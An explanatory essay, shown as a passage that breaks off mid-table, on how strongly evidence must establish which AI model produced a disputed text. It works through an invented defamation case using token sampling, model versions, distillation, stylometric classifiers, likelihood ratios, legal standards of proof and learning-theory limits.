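# Standards of proof for attributing a text to a specific AI model

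## What an attribution claims and how a model produces text

Attributing a text to an AI model means showing which model produced it. AI detection is the simpler task of determining whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Attribution matters when someone has to be held responsible for specific words, and it usually involves a provider, the company or person that runs a model and returns its output to users.

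In an invented dispute, a screenshot is circulating of a 300-word paragraph about Anna Lind, the treasurer of a small charity. According to the paragraph, Lind stole the charity's money and went to prison for it. Both claims are false, and Lind wants to know whom to sue. Tom Reeve, who posted the screenshot, says that a chatbot named Corvid wrote the paragraph on 12 March 2026 in reply to a short question about Lind. The image shows Corvid's name and the reply but cuts off the question. Halden, the company that runs Corvid, says it has no log of any such conversation.

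Real courts already hear similar cases. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of five such disputes, includes the case of Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and the summary accused Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights group, which the complaint did not do. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and Walters could show neither negligence nor harm. None of the reasons given in the review depended on whether ChatGPT had produced the words, which is the first question to settle in Lind's case.

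### From prompt to paragraph

Even if Reeve is telling the truth, the question Reeve typed was only part of the prompt Corvid received, so Reeve could remember it word for word and still not know the whole prompt. Chatbot providers commonly place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's words. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes one at the start of every conversation in the apps for Claude, the company's chatbot. Anthropic revises it periodically and publishes one version for its current models, which is used in some chats with web search off. Other chats use versions it does not publish. Personal data can also be part of the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and the sources it displays under an answer may not include everything that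 shaped the answer.

The model handles all this as tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of one. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters or three quarters of a word in English, and splits "ChatGPT is great!" into six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". The paragraph about Lind would be about 400 tokens. The model produces tokens one at a time, and each choice depends on the prompt and every token so far.

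At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A setting called temperature, T, governs how the scores become probabilities. If ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

p(i) = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T).

A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it across more tokens. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before choosing. Top-k filtering keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p filtering keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

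The software then samples the next token, choosing it at random according to these probabilities. Most modern serving software does this with the Gumbel-Max trick, which *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step. The software draws a random number for each token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the logit and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, which gives each token exactly its assigned probability of being picked. A number called the seed determines all the draws.

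In this simplified example with made-up figures, Corvid has written "In 2019 Lind", and only three continuations are possible. The last two columns use a temperature of 1.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 | Total with seed A | Total with seed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stole | 2.0 | 57% | 72% | 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7 | 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| took | 1.5 | 35% | 27% | 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1 | 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 |
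| joined | 0.0 | 8% | 1% | 0.0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |

If a model runs twice with the same weights, prompt and temperature but different random seeds, it might write "took" in one run and "stole" in the other. Because the model conditions on its own earlier words, the two paragraphs will probably keep diverging.

Fixing the seed removes most of the randomness. In an example from Cohere, a model provider, two requests to "say a random word" with seed 45 both return "onomatopoeia". Cohere warns that updates to the model may invalidate a seed. Microsoft says some variation can remain even with a fixed seed. One cause is tiny numerical differences between runs. People using a chat window do not normally choose or see a seed. Even developers get limited access. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not allow custom temperatures or report token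 probabilities.

### One prompt, many texts, and one text from several models

A model can give an enormous number of replies to the same question. Suppose Corvid had given the 400 tokens of the Lind paragraph a geometric average probability of 0.9 each, which would make the prose very predictable. The chance of getting exactly that sequence would still be only 0.9 to the power 400, or about 5 in 10 million trillion. So even if Reeve is honest, it would be no surprise if Corvid answered the same question with a different paragraph tomorrow.

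The replies vary far less in content than in exact wording. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and used embeddings, which represent text as numbers, to measure how similar the responses were in meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to one prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. There is dispute over how much that figure means. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs expressing different ideas also pass 0.8, so some of the similarity comes from answering the same question. The original study's same-prompt pairs still passed that mark two to three times as often.

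Different models also converge, and for short answers the evidence does not depend on embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models 96 questions with one-word answers and counted exact matches. The models produced "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" in 372 of 816 answers when asked for any word. Longer strings can also match. Jiang and colleagues found that two models in Alibaba's Qwen family generated the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". They also found shared phrases in an advertisement for phone cases generated by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies.

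The chance that two models will independently write the same text falls quickly as the text gets longer. If a second chatbot produced the same 300 words about Lind, that would reasonably suggest copying or a common source. But many models could have written individual sentences in the paragraph, especially the stock ones.

### What "the same model" can mean

Reeve says "Corvid" wrote it. Corvid is a product name, and the system behind a product name changes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company began rolling out an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March 2026 that reduced "teaser-style phrasing". An answer from 12 March and one from a month later could both come from "GPT-5.3 Instant" but differ in the very habits a style expert would look for. In January, OpenAI had changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant through its system prompt. When it withdrew the GPT-5.1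 models from ChatGPT on 11 March, conversations begun with them continued automatically with newer models, so one chat could contain text from two models.

Developers call a model by an identifier, which may or may not refer to a fixed set of weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Some identifiers are aliases, which the provider can point at new weights. Google says that it switches its "latest" alias to each new release of the model, and OpenAI does much the same with "chat-latest". According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each Claude model ID refers to one fixed snapshot, although some models from before the 4.6 generation also have shorter aliases that point to the newest snapshot. To tell which weights an old log refers to, a reader needs to know whether it records an alias or a fixed identifier.

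Anthropic says that even when a model's weights and ID stay the same, other parts of the serving system can change, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, with occasional small effects on behaviour. If a version means one set of weights plus the settings used to serve them, a single pinned ID can cover several versions. OpenAI has offered developers a "system fingerprint" that identifies the current combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration, which comes closer to what an investigator would want.

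Copies and descendants add further candidates:

- A compressed copy stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and computation. It usually keeps the original's name, but its probabilities shift slightly, and now and then it picks a different token.
- A fine-tuned derivative starts from existing weights and continues the training. If the new training data come from another model's outputs, a practice called distillation, the derivative can pick up that model's style. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) tested a Qwen model distilled from GPT with a classifier that could answer only GPT, Claude or Gemini, and the classifier assigned 93.6% of its texts to GPT.
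- A routed request goes to a different model from the one the user picked. ChatGPT, for instance, has used GPT-5.4 mini as a fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the small model did not appear in the menu.

### Five levels of claim

"Corvid wrote it" could therefore mean several things, and they need different proof.

| Level of claim | What it asserts about the Lind paragraph | What it leaves open |
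|---|---|---|
| Some AI | A language model wrote it, and Reeve did not | Which model, and who ran it |
| Provider | It came from a model that Halden runs | Which of Halden's models |
| Family | A model of the Corvid line wrote it | Which release, with what settings |
| Exact version | The weights and settings behind Corvid on 12 March produced it | Who asked for it, when, and with what prompt |
| Recorded session | That version returned it to Reeve's account on 12 March, in reply to a known prompt | Whether the accusation was already in the prompt |

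Accuracy falls steeply from lab to model family to exact model, so an expert could name the lab almost without error and still be able to say very little about the version. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, generated stories, news articles and op-eds with 34 models from 11 labs, then asked other models to name the source of each text without a list of candidates. The best of them, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right lab for 59.9% of the texts, the right family for 41.0% and the exact model for 10.7%. On texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, it named the right lab 99.8% of the time. Yet it identified the exact model for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

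Attribution can be unreliable even when the choice is narrowed to two models from the same family. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a classifier had to identify which of two such models had written a text, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. With all its hand-built features combined, it scored between 61% and 83%, depending on the pair. An embedding-based method scored 92% on the easiest pair but only 62% on the hardest.

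The first step down the table is unreliable for another reason. Desai and colleagues found that their three strongest detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to Claude. This is consistent with Anthropic's reports that the developers of both had distilled Claude. A paragraph in Corvid's style may therefore come from a model that was trained on Corvid's output and that Halden has never run.

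Proof at one level also does not always establish the levels above it. Anyone with the hardware can run a model whose weights are public, so identifying the exact version of such a model does not identify the provider. Claude's weights are private, but customers can reach the models through Amazon's and Google's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own. If Corvid has a million users, any of them might have asked for the paragraph, even if the version is certain. Any figure for the strength of the evidence has to be calculated for the level in dispute. This includes a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the named model wrote the text than if something else did.

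### Could have written, did write

Almost any language model could, in the weakest sense, have written the Lind paragraph, because the formula above gives every token a probability greater than zero. A sequence is impossible only if filtering removes one of its tokens. It is more useful to claim that the paragraph is typical of Corvid, or that Corvid's version of 12 March gives it a high probability, but either is still a claim about what the model could have done.

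Karvonen and colleagues make this distinction when they discuss an older family of checks, in which a provider hands over a compressed record of the model's internal activity as proof that it ran the right model. A dishonest provider could write any text, feed it through the model afterwards and pass perfectly. Such a check establishes what they call reconstructability, but not generation authenticity, which is whether the model's sampling actually produced the text. Reeve could use a simpler method, editing the words on the web page before taking the screenshot, and could insert a paragraph that another chatbot wrote in imitation of Corvid.

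Even a genuine output may not be the model's own composition. If Reeve pasted in a finished paragraph about Lind and asked Corvid to correct the spelling or translate it from Swedish, Corvid would have produced every token in the screenshot. A complete log would confirm this, but the accusation would still be Reeve's. For each text, Desai and colleagues ask separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. How much editing it takes for human prose to count as AI prose is partly a matter of definition. Their benchmarks count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, including a set in which the median edit changed 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing.

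A model can also present text it composed as a quotation. James Keene, who is suing Google, alleges that its AI Overviews described Keene as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", and that the Wikipedia article did not say this. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports the complaint, whose claims remain unproven. A source named in the output is therefore weak evidence of copying, and an investigator has to check both the source itself and the prompt.

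### The kinds of evidence

An investigator could try six methods on the Lind paragraph. Stylometric analysis compares its wording, punctuation and structure with the typical output of candidate models. Re-prompting sends the best available reconstruction of Reeve's question to Corvid and compares the new replies with the screenshot. Tests for model change compare a service's answers at different times to establish whether the current Corvid is the version that ran on 12 March. Recomputation runs the claimed version over a recorded prompt and output to check whether it would have produced those tokens. A watermark test uses a secret key to look for a statistical pattern that the provider's software placed in the word choices during generation. The sixth method is to check for a provider record, which is a log or signed receipt made at the time that links the prompt, output, version, account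 and hour, but Halden says it has none.

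## How strong the evidence must be

With no log from Halden, Lind's lawyers hire a style expert. The expert runs the paragraph through a classifier that assigns every text to one of five model families, and the result is Corvid. This invented classifier is right 84% of the time on texts of known origin, and its errors fall evenly on the other four families. The chance that Corvid wrote the paragraph is 84% only if, before the test, all five families were equally likely to be the source and no other source was possible.

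### What one result is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief:

LR = P(evidence | Corvid wrote it) / P(evidence | something else wrote it).

Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, explain the likelihood ratio with two urns. One holds 99 red balls and 1 green, and the other holds 99 green and 1 red. Someone picks an urn, draws a ball and gets red. The probability of red is 99% from the mostly red urn and 1% from the mostly green one, so the likelihood ratio is 99 in favour of the mostly red urn.

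The ratio does not give the probability that the ball came from that urn, which also depends on how the person chose. The odds form of Bayes' rule combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. If the person picks the mostly green urn 99 times in 100, the prior odds on the other urn are 1 to 99, and the posterior odds after drawing a red ball are only even.

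In Lind's case the evidence is the classifier's verdict, "Corvid". The classifier labels 84% of Corvid's texts "Corvid". It misclassifies 16% of the other families' texts and labels a quarter of those "Corvid", which is 4% of the other families' texts. The likelihood ratio is 0.84/0.04 = 21.

If the five families were equally likely beforehand, the prior odds on Corvid were 1 to 4. Multiplying by 21 gives 5.25 to 1, or an 84% probability that Corvid wrote the paragraph. But if Reeve almost always uses a chatbot from one of the other four families, and Corvid's prior probability was only 1 in 100, the same classifier verdict gives odds of 21 to 99, or a probability of 17.5%.

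A verdict for another family would also be evidence, though weaker, and it would count against Corvid. The classifier fails to name Corvid for 16% of Corvid's texts and 96% of the others, so the ratio is 0.16/0.96, or one sixth. Such a verdict therefore divides the odds that Corvid wrote the text by 6, whereas a verdict for Corvid multiplies them by 21. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* calculates ratios for firearms examiners in the same way, from the rates at which they reach each decision on known samples. The method works even for "inconclusive" decisions, and the ratio does not depend on how common true matches are.

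The prosecutor's fallacy is to ignore the prior odds. An advocate commits it by saying, "The classifier names Corvid for only 4% of other models' texts, so there is only a 4% chance that another model wrote this." But 4% is the probability that the classifier names Corvid if another model wrote the text. If the prior probability that Corvid wrote the text is 1 in 100, the probability that another model wrote it, given that the classifier named Corvid, is about 83%.

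Very large likelihood ratios can mislead in the same way. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* describes a search through 100,000 guns, each equally likely to have fired the shot. A match with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 still leaves odds of only about 1 to 10 that the matching gun fired it.

Lind's prior odds have to come from the rest of the case, including Reeve's account, the screenshot and the missing log. For this reason, *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”*, which concerns forensic pathologists and anthropologists, puts prior odds outside the expert's competence. Posterior odds depend on prior odds, so they are also outside the expert's competence. A style expert who follows that advice can tell the court that the verdict is 21 times more probable if Corvid wrote the paragraph, but not that Corvid probably wrote it.

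### Sources missing from the list

The figure of 84% comes from a closed set, meaning a candidate list known to contain the true source. Lind's case is an open set, because the paragraph may have come from outside the five families. Reeve may have written it, or it may have come from a sixth family or a small model trained on Corvid's output. A classifier with only five labels will assign every text to one of the five families, even if none of them produced it.

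Closed-set accuracy doesn't measure how often a classifier labels texts from outside the list "Corvid". For imitators, the rate can be very high. The classifier labelled the GPT-distilled Qwen model's texts "GPT" 93.6% of the time. If it labelled texts from a model distilled from Corvid "Corvid" equally often, the likelihood ratio for Corvid against that model would be 0.84/0.936, or about 0.9, which is very slight evidence for the imitator.

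Usually several other sources could have written the text, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio is a weighted average of the probability of the evidence under each one. Lund and Iyer write it as Σ wⱼ P(evidence | source j), where wⱼ is the probability that source j wrote the text if the named model did not. If the distilled model has a weight of 10% and the four other families share the remaining 90%, the denominator is 0.1 × 0.936 + 0.9 × 0.04, or about 0.13, and the ratio falls from 21 to 6.5. If the distilled model has a weight of 50%, the ratio is only 1.7.

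Morrison (2022), in *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*, says that the numerator of the likelihood ratio measures similarity and the denominator measures typicality. A style report that lists everything the paragraph shares with Corvid's prose covers only similarity. Almost every model names an oak when asked for a tree, so the answer "oak" has a likelihood ratio close to 1 even though it matches Corvid's usual answer.

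### Turning scores into ratios

Many tools give a number instead of a verdict. One might report a similarity of 0.93 between the paragraph and Corvid's known writing, and a chatbot asked to name the source might say it is 95% confident in its answer. Neither number is a likelihood ratio. The similarity score doesn't account for how common the shared features are in writing from other sources. The stated confidence is at best a posterior probability, which depends on prior odds that nobody has chosen for this case.

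The remedy is calibration, which means adjusting a system's numbers to match how often it is right. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) explain it with weather forecasts in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. If it rains on only 60% of them, the forecasts overstate the chance. To check the chatbot's claim, an analyst would collect many texts of known origin for which it said "95%" and count how many it got right.

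To convert similarity scores into likelihood ratios, analysts usually run the tool on pairs of texts, some from the same source and some from different sources, and fit a logistic regression to the results. This gives a line, log LR = α + βx, where x is the raw score, which the analyst uses to calculate the ratio for the disputed text. Barlow and colleagues, who study human authors, found no existing method in that field that produces well-calibrated ratios without such a step. They tested two simpler corrections on fifteen collections of text, and the better one beat logistic regression in about 45% of tests.

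A common score for the finished system is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

C = ½ [ average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source cases + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source cases ].

Lower scores are better, and a useless system that always reports a ratio of 1 scores exactly 1. The invented classifier scores 0.45 if it reports a ratio of 21 when it names Corvid and one sixth when it does not. If it instead reported 1,000 and 1/1,000 for the same verdicts, it would be right just as often, but exaggerating the strength of the evidence would raise its score to 0.998, practically the same as the useless system's.

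The known cases also have to resemble the disputed one. For Lind that means 300-word accusations against private people, written by Corvid as it was in March 2026 and by realistic alternatives, all with system prompts that an outsider may never see. Barlow and colleagues point out that comparable texts are hard to find for malicious writing such as threats, and that there is no clear rule for how similar the texts must be. The expert therefore has to decide, and an opposing expert can attack that decision. An expert testing a model has one advantage over an expert studying a human suspect, because a model that is still running can generate as many accusations as the test needs.

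### Giving the ratio to a juror

Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, object to the common practice of having jurors multiply their own prior odds by an expert's likelihood ratio. In Bayesian decision theory, all the terms in Bayes' rule come from the same person. Jurors can use the theory to keep their own beliefs consistent, but it gives them no reason to replace their own likelihood ratio with someone else's.

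An expert's likelihood ratio and a juror's can differ greatly, because people consider different alternatives and weight them differently. An expert who leaves out distilled models gets 21 for the Lind paragraph. A juror who gives them a 10% weight should use 6.5, but can't know that if the expert reports only 21. Lund and Iyer want experts to show the range of ratios that reasonable assumptions can produce, and how the range widens as the definition of "reasonable" becomes looser.

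In a commentary also titled *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) reply with a proof by the statistician I. J. Good that the likelihood ratio is the only admissible measure of evidential value. Good assumes that the value of evidence is some function f(x, y), where x is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true and y is its probability if the second is true. Adding an irrelevant fact, such as the result of a coin toss, that has probability θ under both hypotheses changes these probabilities to θx and θy. It cannot change the value of the evidence, so f(x, y) = f(θx, θy) for every θ. Only functions of x/y satisfy this.

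The proof is sound given its assumptions, and it shows that a person who has x and y should look at their ratio. But it does not answer Lund and Iyer's objection that the expert and the juror may not have the same x and y.

Other defenders dispute that anyone recommends accepting an expert's likelihood ratio blindly. Morrison (2017), in *A response to “NIST experts urge caution in use of courtroom evidence presentation method”*, grants that some of the concerns are legitimate but calls the argument a strawman. Gittelson, Berger and colleagues, in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, say all sides agree that a decision maker should not accept the ratio without further consideration. They add that courts often examine its basis at length. That narrows the dispute to what jurors should then do with the ratio. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*,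 observe that few forensic texts explain this.

The objection seems right about how to report attribution evidence, even if the ratio is the right thing to calculate. Lind's expert should state the 84% and the 4%, name the alternatives the tests covered, and show how the ratio changes when the alternatives include distilled models.

### Legal thresholds

Courts decide facts by standards of proof, which they define in words. American courts use three main ones:

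- The balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence, means more likely than not. It applies in most civil cases, and Lind would have to meet it to show that Corvid produced the words.
- Clear and convincing evidence means that the claim is highly probable. It applies to some civil questions with serious consequences. A public figure suing for defamation, for example, has to prove to this standard that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk.
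- Proof beyond reasonable doubt is for criminal convictions. If prosecutors charged Reeve with forging the screenshot, they would have to meet it.

This table gives the likelihood ratio needed to reach each threshold from different starting probabilities. The balance of probabilities means anything above 50%. Courts have fixed no percentage for the other two standards, so the 75% and 95% used here are only illustrative.

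| Threshold | Prior probability 1 in 2 | Prior probability 1 in 5 | Prior probability 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities (over 50%) | over 1 | over 4 | over 99 |
| Clear and convincing (say 75%) | 3 | 12 | 297 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt (say 95%) | 19 | 76 | 1,881 |

A likelihood ratio of 21 meets all three thresholds if the rest of the evidence is evenly balanced, but none of them if that evidence gives only a 1 in 100 chance that the text came from Corvid. So no fixed level of accuracy can make a classifier "good enough for court". A believable witness who saw Reeve type the question might help Lind's case more than a better classifier would.

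### Getting the evidence admitted

A judge must admit evidence before a jury can weigh it, and the tests for admitting it are different. Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence covers authentication, which means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. The threshold is low, since the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item authentic, and a witness with knowledge can supply it. Reeve could probably get the screenshot admitted by testifying, "This is what I saw on my screen." The jury could still decide that Reeve was lying. There are separate ways to authenticate business records, which would matter if Halden found a log.

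Halden's lawyers could challenge the screenshot, but they would need a reason specific to it. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to Peterson's case.

Expert testimony must meet a stricter test. Under Rule 702, the party calling the expert has to show that the testimony is more likely than not the product of reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court gave federal judges a list of factors for assessing reliability. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) summarizes them: whether the technique can be tested, whether it has been peer-reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and its acceptance among scientists in the field.

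A style classifier can be tested well, since anyone with access to the models can generate texts of known origin. Its error rate is harder to state, because published accuracies apply to particular models, text types and candidate lists, and models change within months. Controlling standards are probably its weakest point, because two competent experts could choose different candidate lists for Lind's paragraph and report very different ratios. Mikros raises similar doubts about tools that detect AI text, and argues that forensic linguists need to validate their methods across diverse populations.

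### The proposed rules for AI evidence

Rule 702 applies to experts, but Lind could try to do without one by pasting the paragraph into a chatbot, asking which model wrote it, and telling the court the answer. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), current rules have a gap here, because none squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the culprit.

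Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, rewrote the proposal in May after mixed public comments. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances. In its draft note, the committee tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in conditions similar to the case, what records it keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, a party could still rely on an expert's account of the system's training and on validation studies showing a low error rate.

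Rule 707 would cover the classifier's result for the Lind paragraph, but probably not the paragraph itself, because Lind offers the paragraph as the statement Lind is suing over, not as an expert opinion about who stole the money.

Under the committee's draft Rule 901(c), a party who alleges that generative AI fabricated an item, including text, would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, and the testimony of a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough. This would make Reeve's screenshot harder to admit if Halden had evidence that Reeve used an image generator or another chatbot to fake it. But the draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, which is an odd limit for disputes over chat screenshots. If Reeve had typed new words into the web page before taking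 the screenshot, the ordinary low threshold would still apply.

Neither rule was in force in late 2026. The committee decided in May not to send the revised Rule 707 out for comment again, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee is holding Rule 901(c) in reserve because courts have seen few deepfake disputes. In the survey the committee relied on, 15 of 931 judges had dealt with one, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026). The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether either rule is needed, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

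The low number of disputes is weak evidence that there are few fakes, because nobody challenges a fake that everyone believes. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), the existing system is based on the premise that judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough, or at least notice when they cannot.

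### England and Wales

English civil courts also use the balance of probabilities, but they have no general intermediate standard like clear and convincing evidence. The House of Lords confirmed in *Re B* (2008) that there is only one civil standard. In criminal trials, judges tell jurors that they must be sure of guilt.

Authentication works almost the other way round in English civil cases. Under the Civil Procedure Rules, a party who receives a document in disclosure is taken to admit that it is authentic unless they give notice requiring the other side to prove it at trial. If Lind sued in London and disclosed the screenshot, Halden would have to give that notice in time or be taken to admit that the screenshot is authentic.

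English law is less settled on likelihood ratios. Morrison lists the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales among the bodies that endorse them, and the regulator also emphasises validation under casework conditions. Yet in *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal quashed a murder conviction after a footwear examiner had used likelihood ratios based on uncertain data about how common the shoes were. The court objected to using such formulas without a firm statistical base. An attribution expert in England can expect the same challenge, because nobody has reliable figures for how common each model's output is among defamatory paragraphs.

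### Deciding outside court

Most attribution disputes never reach a judge, so the people who decide them have to set their own threshold. A simple rule is to compare the harm of making a false accusation, C, with the harm of failing to make a true one, M. Accusing does less expected harm than not accusing only when the odds that the accusation is true exceed C/M. Someone who thinks a false accusation is nine times worse than a missed one would need odds above 9 to 1, or a probability above 90%.

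A university needs to be especially careful because it checks so many people. Suppose it allows students to use its own assistant but bans Corvid, and 50 of 1,000 students use Corvid anyway. The classifier with a likelihood ratio of 21 would correctly flag 42 of them, but it would also flag 38 of the 950 students who followed the rules, so nearly half of the accusations would be false. To be 95% sure before punishing anyone, the university would need a likelihood ratio of 361 when 5% of students use Corvid. A classifier result can justify talking to the student and looking at earlier drafts, but it should not decide the case.

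A newsroom has more freedom, because it can choose a claim that its evidence supports. "Reeve posted a screenshot that appears to show Corvid accusing Lind" needs much less proof than "Corvid accused Lind". If the stronger claim is wrong, the story defames Halden, and a correction will not reach everyone who read it. Either version also repeats the false accusation against Lind, so the editor has to make clear that it is false. A style match alone is not enough to support the stronger claim. Before publishing it, a newsroom should ask Halden to respond and ask Reeve to open the original conversation in front of a reporter.

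An incident investigator, who has to find out which system failed and prevent a repeat, needs different thresholds at different stages. At the start, a ratio of 21 is more than enough to decide which provider to ask first to preserve its logs. A wrong guess wastes a few hours, but the logs could expire while the investigator waits for better evidence. Naming a cause in the final report requires much stronger evidence, which usually has to identify the exact version or the recorded session. If the investigator blames the wrong version, Halden may withdraw a harmless model and leave the faulty one running.

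## Whether text alone can identify a model in principle

The expert's likelihood ratio of 21 came from one classifier, and another method might do much better. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) argue in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* that in realistic settings no method can trace text to a specific model from the text alone, even with unlimited samples. Their proof is valid, but it depends on an odd assumption about what the investigator gets to see.

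### Models as sets of strings

The argument comes from formal learning theory, where a "language" is a set of strings. Cebrian and colleagues treat a model as the set of all texts it can produce. Identifying the model then means working out which set the samples came from.

E. M. Gold defined the standard version of this problem in 1967. A learner knows the candidate languages and sees strings from one of them in any order, and every string in that language eventually appears. The learner guesses the language after each string and succeeds if the guesses eventually become correct and stop changing.

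Gold showed that identifying a source from its text alone can be impossible when there are infinitely many candidates. Suppose a model called Corvid can write strings of any length, and for every number k there is a cut-down Corvid that stops at k letters. Some cut-down version could have produced all the strings an investigator has seen so far. An investigator who always guesses the smallest version that fits will never settle on an answer if the source is the full Corvid. One who settles on the full Corvid may be wrong, and no later string will reveal the mistake. Cebrian and colleagues think fine-tuning creates this situation in practice, because someone could train a model to produce any finite set of texts and nothing else.

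In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that identification is possible exactly when each candidate language has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that no smaller candidate contains in full. If the list of candidates is finite, every language has a tell-tale, because we can form one by taking, for each smaller candidate, one string from the language that the smaller candidate cannot produce.

That gives four cases:

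| Number of candidates | Models as plain sets of strings | Models that assign probabilities to strings |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Can be unidentifiable (Gold) | Can be unidentifiable (follows from Gold) |
| Finite | Identifiable (Angluin) | Can be unidentifiable (Cebrian and colleagues) |

The bottom right-hand case is the new one, and the proof needs only two models. Both can write strings of the letter x of any length, but with different probabilities. For example, the first writes a single "x" with probability 3/8 and the second with probability 5/8. An adversary shows the investigator x, xx, xxx and so on, in order of length. The sequence is the same whichever model is the source, so the investigator cannot use it to identify the source, however long it gets.

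### Which strings, and how often

The investigator in that proof learns which strings occur but never how often. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random samples would eventually reveal the difference. For their own pair of models, very few samples would be needed. The first model produces strings of odd length half the time, and the second does so five times in six. If an investigator draws 20 strings at random and 10 of them have odd length, those strings are 357 times as probable under the first model as under the second.

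They also call their setting the most favourable one for defenders, because the data are unlimited, and infer that if attribution fails there, it will surely fail with less data. This doesn't follow, because the adversary's ordering removes information that even a small random sample contains.

People select what they publish, but this is far from completely hiding how often a model produces a given paragraph. Reeve might have asked Corvid the same question 50 times and posted the worst reply, but that would raise the chance of any particular paragraph appearing by a factor of 50 at most.

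Vitányi and Chater (2017) prove in *Identification of Probabilities* that a learner given independent random samples can identify the right distribution with probability 1, even among infinitely many candidates, provided that a computer program could list them. The learner keeps choosing the earliest candidate on the list that agrees well enough with the observed frequencies, and eventually the choice stops changing. Identification is therefore possible in principle under these conditions, but the theorem would be no use to a court, because it doesn't give the number of samples needed and the learner never knows that its choice has become final.

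### How the evidence grows with length

For two known models, A and B, the likelihood ratio for a whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log LR = Σₙ log [ p_A(yₙ) / p_B(yₙ) ],

where p_A(yₙ) is the probability that A gives to the nth token after the prompt and all the earlier tokens. If A wrote the text, each token adds, on average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. This is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Over N tokens at an average divergence of D, the expected total is N × D.

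Two illustrative cases at 300 tokens show how much depends on D. The last column assumes that the total is roughly normally distributed across texts, which would make its variance twice its mean.

| Average divergence per token | Expected log LR | Corresponding ratio | Texts by A that favour B |
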